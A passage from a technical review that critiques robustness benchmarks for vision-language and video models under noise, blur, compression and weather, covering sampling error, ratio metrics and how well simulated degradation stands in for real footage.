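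INFACT's garbled subtitles are stronger evidence because they leave most of the picture and the questions unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a clean accuracy of 53.1%, kept 97% of its correct answers, compared with the 78% it would have kept by guessing afresh. On the factuality questions, eight open models have a temporal sensitivity of exactly zero, as they gave the same answer every time, whether or not it was a guess.

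Results on still images support the same conclusion. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted pictures by up to 16 pixels and moved the strip pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. Over about 28,000 trials, Qwen3-VL-2B lost 694 correct answers and gained 618. Its resist rate was 0.96, but would have been 0.84 if it had guessed afresh each time. Guessing produces nearly equal gains and losses like these, and the numbers are consistent with a model that changes about a quarter of its guesses.

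The share of guesses that change probably depends on how much the input changes. Changing a few pixels or a line of subtitles may leave most guesses the same, while adding noise to every frame may change many more. INFACT's resist rates of around 0.80 could reflect mostly real damage, mostly new guesses or a mix of the two, and the published scores are not enough to tell which.

Testers can measure how much a model's answers vary without degradation by adding a run on equivalent but not identical clean input, such as a slightly shifted picture or frames sampled a fraction of a second later. Running the same file twice won't reveal this variation if the model's output is deterministic. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) turned off random sampling, and a two-pixel shift still changed a model's answer about whether a picture showed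 two butterflies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution by running a null test on two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference to find.

If the control run had a resist rate of 0.96 and the blurred run 0.80, blur would account for up to 16 points of loss. If both were near 0.80, there would be little evidence that blur did harm. The control may still understate guessing, because a small shift disturbs the input less than heavy blur does.

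Counting the answers that change from wrong to right provides another check. Fresh guesses gain as many correct answers as they lose on average, so they cancel out in the accuracy drop, Δ. Under the same assumptions, Δ/(a − 1/m) is the share of known answers lost to the perturbation. This equals the relative corruption error when accuracy without the video is at chance, as it nearly is on INFACT. However, Yang and colleagues report only resist rates for the altered clips, and the drop can't be calculated from those without the gains.

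### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, so every score has a margin of error. For accuracy a on N questions, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N). Saxena and colleagues report using 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points at an accuracy of 35%.

The true standard error is probably larger. No whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives 31.5% or 40.7%, two of the reported clean accuracies. The clean accuracies of all nine main models on MMMU-Pro are consistent with 324 questions, which would raise the standard error to about 2.6 points.

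Treating the clean and corrupted scores as independent samples would give their difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. But the questions are the same in both runs, and most answers don't change. The paired standard error depends only on the answers that do:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{L + G - (L-G)^2}{N}}.$$

On MMMU-Pro, low-severity corruption turned 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right, averaged over models. With 324 questions, the paired standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.1 points, less than a third of the unpaired standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this kind of reduction in standard error "free" when two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model tested under two conditions.

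Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, but not the noise in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates the two separately. In paired comparisons of models on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. In that case, averaging several answers to each question would reduce the noise more than adding a modest number of questions.

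Altered versions of the same question are not independent. Bench-C has 80,655 corrupted items that come from 849 questions, so treating each item as a separate observation would make the margins of error far too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles a similar problem with paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small.

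### Ratios with small denominators

Dividing by the visual gain makes sense when the gain is large. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMBench, the gain is 48.2 points with a standard error of about two points, so the denominator is reliable to within a few percent. On MMMU-Pro, the same model's gain is 7.1 points, or 23 questions out of 324. Its standard error is about 3.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent, and pairing them would reduce it by an unknown amount.

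High-severity enlargement and elastic warping each lowered this model's accuracy by 7.4 points. The relative corruption error, which divides that loss by the accuracy gained from seeing the clean picture, is 104%. Saxena and colleagues call the two settings "truly adversarial" because the model did worse with the corrupted picture than with none. If the total is indeed 324 questions, that conclusion depends on a single question, since the model lost 24 correct answers to each corruption and had gained 23 from the clean picture. The ratio would be about 200% if the visual gain were one unpaired standard error lower, and about 70% if it were one standard error higher.

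The model's mean relative corruption error over all 133 settings is −6.8%, so corruption improved its accuracy on average. In absolute terms, the improvement is about half a point, or one or two questions. Saxena and colleagues take the negative value as confirmation that the model barely relies on the images. The small visual gain already supports that conclusion, and the negative value adds little further evidence.

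The visual gain also changes with the wording of the no-image prompt, so a ratio should always appear with the drop and gain used to calculate it.

### Averages and worst cases

For the same model on MMBench, the mean drop over the 133 settings is about two points, but the worst drop is 26.3 points. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst drop and a severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings where a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B fails severely in 13 of the 133 settings, or 9.8%. An average is suitable for an application whose images have many kinds of mild damage, provided the mix resembles the benchmark's. For an application that enlarges every picture, the relevant figure is the result for enlargement.

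Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether five open models change their answers when images are altered in nearly harmless ways. They used NaturalBench, whose questions mostly have two possible answers, and made 27 versions of each image with small shifts, crops, rotations and text overlays. A single alteration changed 4–9% of answers, depending on the model, but about a third of the images had at least one changed answer across the 27 versions.

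Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on 36% of images. If changes were random, at 7% per version, about 86% of images would have changed at least once in 27 tries. The instability is therefore concentrated in certain questions, often ones the model answers badly. Its accuracy was 88% on images where its answer never changed and 79% overall, which implies roughly 56% on the rest. That is not far above chance with two options, and fits the idea that much of the instability comes from guesses.

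A worst-case figure should state how many alterations were tested, because each one is another chance for an answer to change. The largest of many noisy drops in score also tends to overstate the true worst case. Testers can guard against this overstatement by using half of the questions to find the worst setting and the other half to measure its drop.

Saxena and colleagues' version of ImageNet-C's normalized error rate, like the original, mostly reflects clean accuracy. On this measure, InternVL3.5-14B is the most robust model on MMMU-Pro, making 85.0% as many errors as the reference model on corrupted images, but it already makes only 84.3% as many on clean images.

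### Scores based on answer probabilities

A model that gives the right option a probability of 95% on a clean picture and 40% on a blurred one may count as fully stable, because its top choice is the same. Sui and colleagues designed the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) to register such changes. It starts from the probabilities p₁ to p_K that the model assigns to the K options, and computes an uncertainty S and a calibration error C for each item:

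$$S = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}, \qquad C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y] - \max_k p_k\,\right|.$$

S is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads it evenly. C is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. With ΔS and ΔC for the changes from clean to corrupted input, and [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

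$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+.$$

The first product penalizes a model that becomes more certain while its calibration gets worse, and the second penalizes one that becomes less certain while its calibration improves. Scores can range from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the right option on a clean picture and splits the rest evenly among three others. If blur lowers that probability to 40%, C rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the score is −0.30, even though the model still answers correctly. If blur instead makes the model assign 97% to a wrong option, C rises to 0.97 and S falls by 0.56, so the score is −0.67 − 0.67 × 0.56 ≈ −1.04.

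This is useful for examining how a model fails, but the score counts a loss of confidence as a fault. A careful viewer would also become less sure when blur makes a picture harder to read. The second product even reduces the credit a model gets for holding a wrong answer less firmly. Testers also need the probabilities, which some proprietary models don't expose.

The score adds little to the accuracy drop when ranking models. Across the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.96, and no model moves by more than two places. They nevertheless conclude that the two measures are "not highly consistent", citing Falcon2-VLM, which beats mPLUG-Owl3 on one and loses to it on the other.

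They also use the score to explain 28 cases in which the mildest corruption raised a model's accuracy. The score was negative in all 28, and they conclude that the gains are often illusory. The counts of gained and lost answers support the same conclusion more simply. The largest net gain was 11 answers (40 gained and 29 lost), with a standard error of about 8. None of the 28 gains is clearly distinguishable from chance, and one would expect some gains of this size among 247 combinations of model and corruption.

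### Choosing questions that separate models

Bench-C's questions are not a random sample. Sui and colleagues started with about 4,000 candidate questions and found that models answered many of them the same way regardless of the corruption. These questions pull every model's average drop towards zero and make differences between models harder to see.

To find more informative questions, they ran three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, on every corrupted version. For each question, model and type of corruption, they measured how much the answer varied over the five severities. If π_k is the share of the five answers that chose option k, the measure is

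$$\frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K},$$

which is 0 when all five answers agree. They averaged this over models and corruptions, discarded questions that scored 0, and chose among the rest by this average plus a measure of how much a question differed from those already selected. The 849 survivors make up about a fifth of the candidates. When computing the benchmark's overall results, Sui and colleagues weight each question by its variability again.

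This makes Bench-C a stress test, and its average drops overestimate how often corruption would change answers to ordinary questions. The selection probably also favors questions on which the small models were guessing, since guesses change easily. None of the three small models is among the 13 tested, so the team did not select questions based on the tested models' own failures.

Selecting questions with small models can also exclude informative ones. If all three models give the same wrong answer for every version of a difficult chart, the question scores 0 and is dropped. A stronger model might read the clean chart correctly but fail when it is blurred, so Bench-C would lack a question that reveals that model's weakness.

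## Degraded images and frames

Blur, fog and a black square over part of a picture each remove different information. The table lists the main families of visual operators, with some of the weakest and strongest settings that Saxena and colleagues used in VLM-RobustBench.

| Family | Effect on the picture | Example setting, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random error to each pixel, hiding fine texture | Standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 |
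| Blur | Averages neighboring pixels, removing sharp edges and small text | Gaussian blur with a radius of 0.5 to 2.5 pixels |
| Weather | Lays haze, streaks or spots over the scene | Fog at 20% to 100% intensity |
| Compression | Discards fine detail within small blocks | JPEG quality of 80 to 20 |
| Geometry | Moves pixels to new positions | Rotation by 5° to 30° |
| Occlusion | Hides part of the picture completely | Random blocks over 5% to 25% of the area |
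| Resampling | Changes the number of pixels; shrinking discards detail | Shrinking to 75% or 15% of the original size |
| Color and tone | Shifts brightness, contrast or color | Brightness multiplied by 0.7 to 0.1 |

These settings have no common unit. Saxena and colleagues chose three strengths for each operator so that the damage visibly increases, but they did not match "high" fog to "high" noise. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MLLM-IC, a benchmark with five levels for each of 40 kinds of corruption. If a setting has natural limits, its range is divided into five. Otherwise, the top level is the strongest at which people can still recognize the picture. This ties some of the levels to human vision, but recognizing a picture is easier than answering a question about it. Someone may recognize a street through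 heavy blur and still be unable to read the street sign.

### Results of VLM-RobustBench

The benchmark has 133 settings, made up of 42 operators at three severities each and seven more that are either on or off, such as conversion to grayscale. All 11 models are open, have 4 to 30 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results come from the nine that answer directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first. On clean images, the nine score 85–91% on MMBench and 31–42% on MMMU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

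Most settings do little harm. Averaged over models and operators, MMBench accuracy falls by 0.7 points at low severity, 1.9 at medium and 4.6 at high. On MMMU-Pro, where the models depend less on the images, the corresponding losses are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points. A few operators do much more damage, as these average losses on MMBench show (in points, at low / medium / high severity):

| Operator | Qwen3-VL models | InternVL3.5 models |
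|---|---|---|
| Enlargement (upsampling) | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Solarization | 5.5 / 5.0 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 6.7 / 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
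| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Elastic warping bends parts of the picture, and zoom blur smears it outwards from the center. Shot noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in the dark, solarization inverts the bright pixels, and glass blur imitates the view through frosted glass. The largest single loss is 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B on strongly enlarged pictures. Elastic warping lowers scores by up to 28.8 points.

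Enlargement and warping hurt every model family about equally, but the effect of noise varies by family. Strong shot noise lowers the scores of the Gemma and InternVL models by 12–13 points and those of the Qwen and Molmo models by 5–6. A result for one family therefore does not reliably predict how another will perform on grainy images.

Saxena and colleagues emphasize a different comparison. Low-severity glass blur is barely visible but lowers the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while they report a loss of only 1.6 points when the picture is almost black. The figure for darkening is doubtful. In their breakdown by family, the three Qwen models lose 4.0 points, so the other six would have to lose only about 0.4 on average. But darkening turned 3.8–6.6% of those six models' answers from right to wrong, so nearly as many would have to have changed from wrong to right. Even a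 four-point loss would be only about half the loss from mild glass blur.

### Why apparent severity is a poor guide

For a given operator, higher severity usually does more harm. On MMBench, the share of combinations of model and graded operator that lose more than three points rises from 7% at low severity to 45% at high severity. Saxena and colleagues found at least one reversal, where a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one, in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They counted reversals of any size, even a single question. If severity had no effect and the three scores fell in random order, about 83% of cases would include a reversal. Since most losses on MMMU-Pro are under a point, many of its reversals are probably noise.

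One operator's "low" setting can't be reliably compared with another's "high", because no one calibrated them against each other. Some low settings are not mild. Glass blur normally smooths the image and randomly swaps nearby pixels, but the published settings vary only the smoothing. If the swaps are equally strong at every level, the low setting scrambles the image as much as the higher settings do but smooths it less, which would explain why glass blur does less harm as its nominal severity rises.

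Solarization has a similar problem. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the low setting inverts every pixel above 200. White paper at 255 becomes 0, the same black as the ink on it. On a chart or a scanned page, the "mildest" setting can therefore hide all the text except gray fringes around the letters. Darkening looks drastic but preserves a lot. Multiplying brightness by 0.1 leaves about 26 of the 256 levels. A person sees a nearly black screen, but the data the model receives still contains the outlines of objects.

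These points follow from the settings and don't require a theory of how models process images. Saxena and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they did not test, based on how vision encoders cut a picture into patches. Warping or scrambling the pixels within a patch may produce features unlike any from training, whereas darkening and compression keep the local layout.

Misalignment between objects and the grid of patches does not seem to explain why models fail. Wani and colleagues shifted images by up to 16 pixels, which also moves everything relative to the grid, and Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell by only about 0.3 points on balance. In MLLM-IC, rotations and other transformations of the whole picture are the least harmful family of corruptions, lowering scores by 1.1 points. Scrambling within patches could still explain the failures. Researchers could test this by applying the same distortion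 to encoders with different patch sizes.

Shrinking a picture removes detail, but it also reduces the number of visual tokens, and either could lower accuracy. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two effects separately, apparently using Qwen2.5-VL. The model answered 44.5% of questions correctly when the pictures' longer edge was 224 pixels and 53.2% when it was 448 pixels. Adding blank margins to the small pictures gave the model more tokens without more detail, and accuracy changed by only −1.1 to +0.8 points. Enlarging the small pictures to 448 pixels with super-resolution, in which another model fills in plausible detail, raised accuracy to 47.3%, closing about a third of the gap with real 448-pixel pictures. These results show that losing detail lowers accuracy much more than losing tokens does.

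This experiment also casts doubt on VLM-RobustBench's largest effect. Enlarging pictures two to four times with super-resolution raised accuracy by about three points, whereas enlarging them three times in VLM-RobustBench lowered it by 12–19 points. Super-resolution also sharpens pictures, but sharpening alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap therefore strengthens the suspicion that VLM-RobustBench's code crops the enlarged pictures.

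MLLM-IC ranks the families differently. The table shows average losses for its 11 models on a smaller version of the benchmark, where they score 65.0% on clean pictures.

| Family in MLLM-IC | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Blur | 9.9 |
| Compression | 8.8 |
| Texture changes | 8.3 |
| Noise | 7.0 |
| Local changes of shape | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 3.5 |
| Weather | 3.1 |
| Color | 1.8 |
| Geometry | 1.1 |

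Compression is almost harmless in VLM-RobustBench but the second most damaging distortion here, while local warping drops from near the top of the ranking to the middle. The benchmarks test different models, but their severity scales probably matter more, because compression that leaves a picture just recognizable is likely to be far harsher than JPEG at quality 20. Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", but on another benchmark's scale they could equally be called fragile to blur and compression.

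In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain failures in terms of shape and texture. They object that the usual explanation, that models rely too much on language and too little on the image, overlooks how differently corruptions disturb perception. The two explanations are compatible, since the type of corruption can explain what a model fails to perceive, and reliance on language can explain why it then guesses.

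*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models can perform better when images depart from what people consider good quality. In VLM-RobustBench, corruption raised accuracy on MMBench in 4–29% of settings, depending on the model. However, the types of corruption that helped on average raised accuracy by only 0.1–0.2 points, which changes in the models' guesses could easily produce.

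### INFACT's noise, blur and compression

Yang and colleagues tested each visual operator at only one nominal strength, so INFACT can't be used to measure how quickly models fail as the damage increases. They added Gaussian noise to every frame, blurred every frame with filters of random size and direction, and re-encoded the videos at about 15% of their original bitrate, which reduced storage from 2.83 GB to 0.43 GB on average. They describe the noise level only as bounded. The table shows resist rates, with the 12 open models averaged.

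| Operator | Half of benchmark | Open models | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Faithfulness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian noise | Factuality | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | Faithfulness | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Motion blur | Factuality | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Compression | Both | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Motion blur harms the open models most of the three and shows the differences between them most clearly. On faithfulness questions with blur, Tarsier-34B kept 61% of its correct answers and InternVL3.5-8B kept 85%. Blur probably hurts more on these questions because many of them concern movement and small visual details. The proprietary models' main advantage is with compressed video. GPT-5.1 handled noise on faithfulness questions no better than the average open model.

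INFACT reports compression results separately for faithfulness and factuality, but the two sets of figures are identical to three decimal places for all 14 models. For noise, the two figures differ by up to 13 points (for PLLaVA-13B). The match can't be a coincidence, so Yang and colleagues either pooled the faithfulness and factuality halves before calculating the compression results or copied one set of results into the wrong table. Either way, the figures can't show whether compression affects faithfulness or factuality more.

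The error also affects the summary scores. Compression makes up a third of the average for visual degradation, which is a third of the overall reliability score. If a model's true compression result for one half were ten points lower than the printed one, its degradation average would fall by 3.3 points and its overall score by 1.1. That drop would be enough to swap neighboring models in the ranking, but not to close the gap between the open models and Gemini 3 Flash.

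Compression seems to do far more harm in INFACT than in VLM-RobustBench. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 1.5% of its answers to strong JPEG compression of still pictures, but 17% of its correct answers to video compression. Part of the difference may be real, because a video compressed to 15% of its bitrate can look fine when little moves but break into blocks when there is a lot of motion. Guessing probably explains another part, since the model answers 90% of the MMBench questions correctly on clean input but only about 55% of INFACT's.

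### Damage that comes and goes

INFACT's noise and blur affect every frame, but a real camera may shake for a second or lose focus when someone walks past. A model can then use the clean frames, but it may also carry an early mistake into them. *Value-Guided Iterative Refinement and the DIQ-H Benchmark for Evaluating VLM Robustness* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIQ-H, which tests this with a series of questions posed while the video plays. Early corruption tests whether a model recovers once the picture clears, late corruption tests whether it remembers what it saw before, and intermittent corruption tests whether its answers stay stable. The corruptions imitate camera shake, sensor noise and compression with H.265, a common video format.

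Wan and colleagues tested models from around 2024. GPT-4o made unfounded statements in 16.7% of its answers and eventually corrected 78.5% of its errors. For Phi-3-Vision, a small open model, the figures were 31.4% and 38.9%. Wan and colleagues interpret uncorrected errors as mistakes that remain after the damage that caused them is gone.

The design makes this hard to confirm. Testers could isolate persistence by showing a model the same clean frames with and without damaged frames before them. Wan and colleagues don't report that comparison or separate results for the three patterns. A model's earlier answers presumably also stay in the conversation, so it may be repeating its own text rather than misreading the new frames. Deleting those answers before the next question would distinguish the two.

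The scores are also hard to compare between models, because DIQ-H increases the damage according to

$$\lambda_t = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{EPI}_{t-1} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{HR}_{t-1},$$

where λ is the strength of the damage at step t, HR is the model's hallucination rate so far and EPI apparently measures how far its errors have spread. A model that makes more mistakes therefore gets worse pictures, which exaggerates the gap between weak and strong models. The correct answers are another source of error. Models generate them, and after refinement 83.3% agreed with labels that people had verified. If about one in six reference answers is wrong, differences of a few points between models mean little.

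PVRBench tests more realistic damage at a larger scale. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) adds 12 kinds of disturbance, including dusk, glare, camera rotation, passing obstacles, fog and rain, to video questions about drone flights through cities and about indoor spaces. The benchmark uses the depth of each scene to place obstacles plausibly and keeps every effect continuous from frame to frame. In one example, a drone should fly straight ahead, but Qwen2.5-VL's answer is to turn left when something blocks the view and to turn right in fog.

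He and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the models' written reasoning from 0 to 5 on qualities such as consistency and attention to the evidence.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, disturbed | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | 55% | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% | 3.82 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 45% | 3.64 | 3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 33% | 3.41 | 2.55 |
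| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after robustness training | 53% | 47% | 3.52 | 2.99 |

The abstract's drops of "up to 35%" are relative, so for Qwen2.5-VL-7B the loss is 18 percentage points. Obstacles lowered every model's accuracy the most. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since an obstacle can hide what a model needs to see to answer the question.

The reasoning grades add little information beyond accuracy. Across the 16 models that He and colleagues did not retrain, the grades on disturbed video have a correlation of about 0.99 with accuracy. GPT-4o, which did the grading and was also one of the models graded, may be giving high grades to reasoning that ends in the right answer, or models with better perception may also reason better. Either way, the grades can't be used to separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning, which is one of the things He and colleagues wanted from the benchmark.

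The last row of the table is more informative because it shows what happened when He and colleagues trained models on pairs of clean and disturbed videos, rewarding them for answering correctly and for responding consistently to both. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14 points higher on the same disturbed videos but only two points higher on clean ones, so most of the accuracy it had lost must still have been recoverable from the damaged footage. In a separate experiment, models trained on only two kinds of disturbance did nearly as well on the others, so they had not simply memorized how particular disturbances, such as fog, look.

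But this training also shuffles the frames and rewards the model for keeping its answer. INFACT's temporal test counts that behavior as a failure when the question depends on the order of events. A model could become more robust on PVRBench by learning to ignore the order of events.

### Resolution, model size and reasoning

Higher resolution improves accuracy, but the gains shrink as images get larger. Li and colleagues resized the images for 1,200 questions to 12 sizes and tested eight models, none of them recent. Average accuracy rose from 39% when the longer edge was 112 pixels to 51% at 448 pixels, 54% at 896 and 55% at 1,344. The benefit depends heavily on the task. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the fitted trend rose by about 46 points for reading text and about two points for judging the overall scene.

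They also report that models that process pictures at their original size are more accurate but less robust than models that cut pictures into tiles. Their measure of instability adds up every change in accuracy between neighboring sizes, including improvements. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst score, 29.9 points, but 23.7 of those are the rise from 36.2% to 59.9%. Its declines add up to about three points, in line with sampling error. A model that gained nothing from a sharper picture would look ideal by this measure. MiniCPM-o-2.6, which uses tiles, also does as badly at the smallest size as the models that don't, so the reported trade-off has little support.

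Larger models seem somewhat more robust to degraded video. INFACT includes three pairs of models that share a family but differ in size. In each pair, the larger model's average resist rate under visual degradation is 2–7 points higher in both halves of the benchmark. Higher accuracy on clean video could explain some of this, but not the result for Qwen2.5-VL on faithfulness questions, where the 32-billion-parameter version is only 0.7 points more accurate than the 7-billion version on clean video but keeps 7 points more of its correct answers. On PVRBench, the relative loss is also smaller for the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, at 21% for the 72-billion version and 35% for the 7-billion version.

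Evidence on the effect of model size is limited for still images. Saxena and colleagues fitted trends to two or three models per family and found that a tenfold increase in size reduces the average loss on MMBench by 0.4 to 1.4 points. On MMMU-Pro, however, the same increase raises the loss for Qwen3-VL by about three points. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested 100 pictures that models with 7 billion and 500 million parameters had both described or answered questions about correctly. Blurring the pictures added three failures for each model, but a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The larger model also ran at reduced numerical precision, which accounted for three points of its sensitivity to blur in a follow-up test.

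A capable model can also lose more points than a weak one because it starts from a higher score. In MLLM-IC, blur lowers GPT-4o's score by 16.9 points and that of LLaVA-1.5, a much older open model, by 8.5. MiniGPT-4, which scores 27.7% on clean pictures, loses almost nothing.

Step-by-step reasoning shows the same effect. Saxena and colleagues compared the direct versions of Qwen3-VL with "Thinking" versions, which the developers trained to reason at length before answering. On MMMU-Pro, reasoning raises clean accuracy a lot, but the losses grow with it (all figures in points or percent):

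| Model | Clean accuracy | Average loss | Worst loss | Accuracy at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 31.5 | −0.5 | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Thinking | 43.5 | 2.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 35.2 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Thinking | 50.0 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 26.9 |

The reasoning versions apparently get more out of a readable picture and lose that advantage when it becomes unreadable, so their larger drop in accuracy need not mean that reasoning makes models more fragile. At the worst setting, both versions score almost the same, close to the 24% that the direct versions score with no picture. On average over the 133 settings, the reasoning versions remain far ahead, at about 46% against 35% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

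Just asking the direct models to think step by step is less useful. On MMBench, it lowers their accuracy on clean images by 0.6–1.5 points and increases the average loss from corruption by roughly 0.6–0.7 points. On MMMU-Pro, it raises the 8-billion-parameter model's clean accuracy from 35.2% to 42.0% but barely helps the smaller model.

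## Simulated against naturally poor footage

In the tests described so far, software produced most of the degradation. Real rain wets the road, scatters headlights, clings to the lens and changes how people drive, and simulated rain may leave these effects out. A test with simulated rain predicts how models will handle real rain only if the models that do well on it also do well on real rainy footage.

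*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and naturally poor footage. The simulated set has 32,523 questions about 10,841 artificially corrupted clips. About 3,000 of the clips show road accidents with added rain, snow, darkness or fog, and the rest show mostly everyday scenes with other damage, such as blur. The real set has 1,716 questions about 572 driving clips filmed in rain, snow, fog, darkness or, in 20 cases, other conditions.

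Each clip comes with three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty. Level 1 covers an obvious object or event, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. Level 2 covers a specific detail, such as how a two-wheeler moved relative to its lane. Level 3 requires combining several observations, for example to count the vehicles waiting on the left at the start.

All 23 open-weight models tested on the simulated set lost 7.8 to 11.4 points of accuracy compared with the original clips. The real clips have no clean originals, so only accuracy can be measured on them, not the drop. The leading proprietary models were tested only on the real set, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 86.4% and GPT-6 Luna 85.1%. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, scored 85.4%. These four received at most 32 shrunken and compressed frames per clip, while many of the other models received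 two frames per second, so small differences between the groups mean little.

### A ranking that reverses

Gemma 4-31B beats Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four kinds of simulated weather but loses to it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four kinds of real weather. He, Zhang and colleagues found similar reversals between other models and describe them as a systematic shift in relative strengths. Cosmos leads Gemma by 6.3 points overall on the real set, with a standard error of about 1.4 points even without pairing, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

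The two sets differ in more than simulation, though. The published losses can be used to calculate how the models compared on the accident clips before simulated weather was added. The table shows Gemma's lead over Cosmos in points.

| Condition | Original accident clips | Same clips, simulated weather | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +2.9 | +5.6 | −7.4 |
| Snow | +2.3 | +3.4 | −5.2 |
| Darkness | +3.9 | +6.9 | −7.0 |
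| Fog | +3.3 | +7.0 | −5.3 |

Gemma was already about three points ahead on the clean clips, and simulated weather added less than three points to that lead. The gap changed much more, by about nine points, between the clean accident clips and the real footage. Real weather may account for some of that change, but the scenes and questions were also different.

Another possible explanation for Cosmos's lead on the real set is that it handles driving footage better in general, whatever the weather. According to the model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-32B*, the company started from Qwen3-VL-32B and trained it further on data that included driving. The resulting model averages 70.2 on self-driving tests, compared with 48.1 for the original.

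GRAPE-Bench tests both the smaller version of Cosmos and Qwen3-VL-8B, which the page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-8B* lists as its base model. Qwen3-VL-8B leads by about three points on the accident clips, and simulated weather barely changes that gap, but Cosmos leads by 4.3 points on the real footage. Familiarity with driving does not fully explain this reversal, because Cosmos does worse than its base on the accident clips even though NVIDIA reports a large improvement on a collision test.

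The questions also come from different sources. An automated pipeline wrote the simulated set's questions and filtered out any that a model could answer from general knowledge. Human annotators wrote the real set's questions or revised AI drafts, and He, Zhang and colleagues describe no such filter for them. All 23 models score higher on the real set than on simulated driving, and all 30 models tested on the real set do best in fog. This is probably because the real clips, especially the foggy ones, have easier questions, not because real weather is easier than simulated weather or because fog helps.

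The same problem affects *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses only real footage. It has about 13,000 test questions on camera, radar and laser-scanner recordings from normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. One task is to judge how visible an object is to each sensor. Only four of the 11 existing models did this best in normal weather, although Yan and colleagues write that most did. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet. The scenes differ from one kind of weather to another, so these differences in score can't be attributed to visibility.

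Despite its problems, simulation preserves at least part of the models' ranking. Across the 23 models, accuracy on simulated driving correlates with accuracy on real footage at about 0.86.

### What paired footage would show

To separate the effects of weather and scene, testers would need to film each stretch of road in dry weather and in real rain, then add artificial rain to a copy of the dry clip. They could then compare how much accuracy each model loses in artificial and in real rain. If Cosmos already led Gemma on the dry clips, the reversal would come from the scenes or questions. If Gemma led on the dry clips and in artificial rain but fell behind in real rain, the reversal would come from differences between artificial and real rain. Traffic never repeats exactly, so questions about other road users would need a separate correct answer for each drive.

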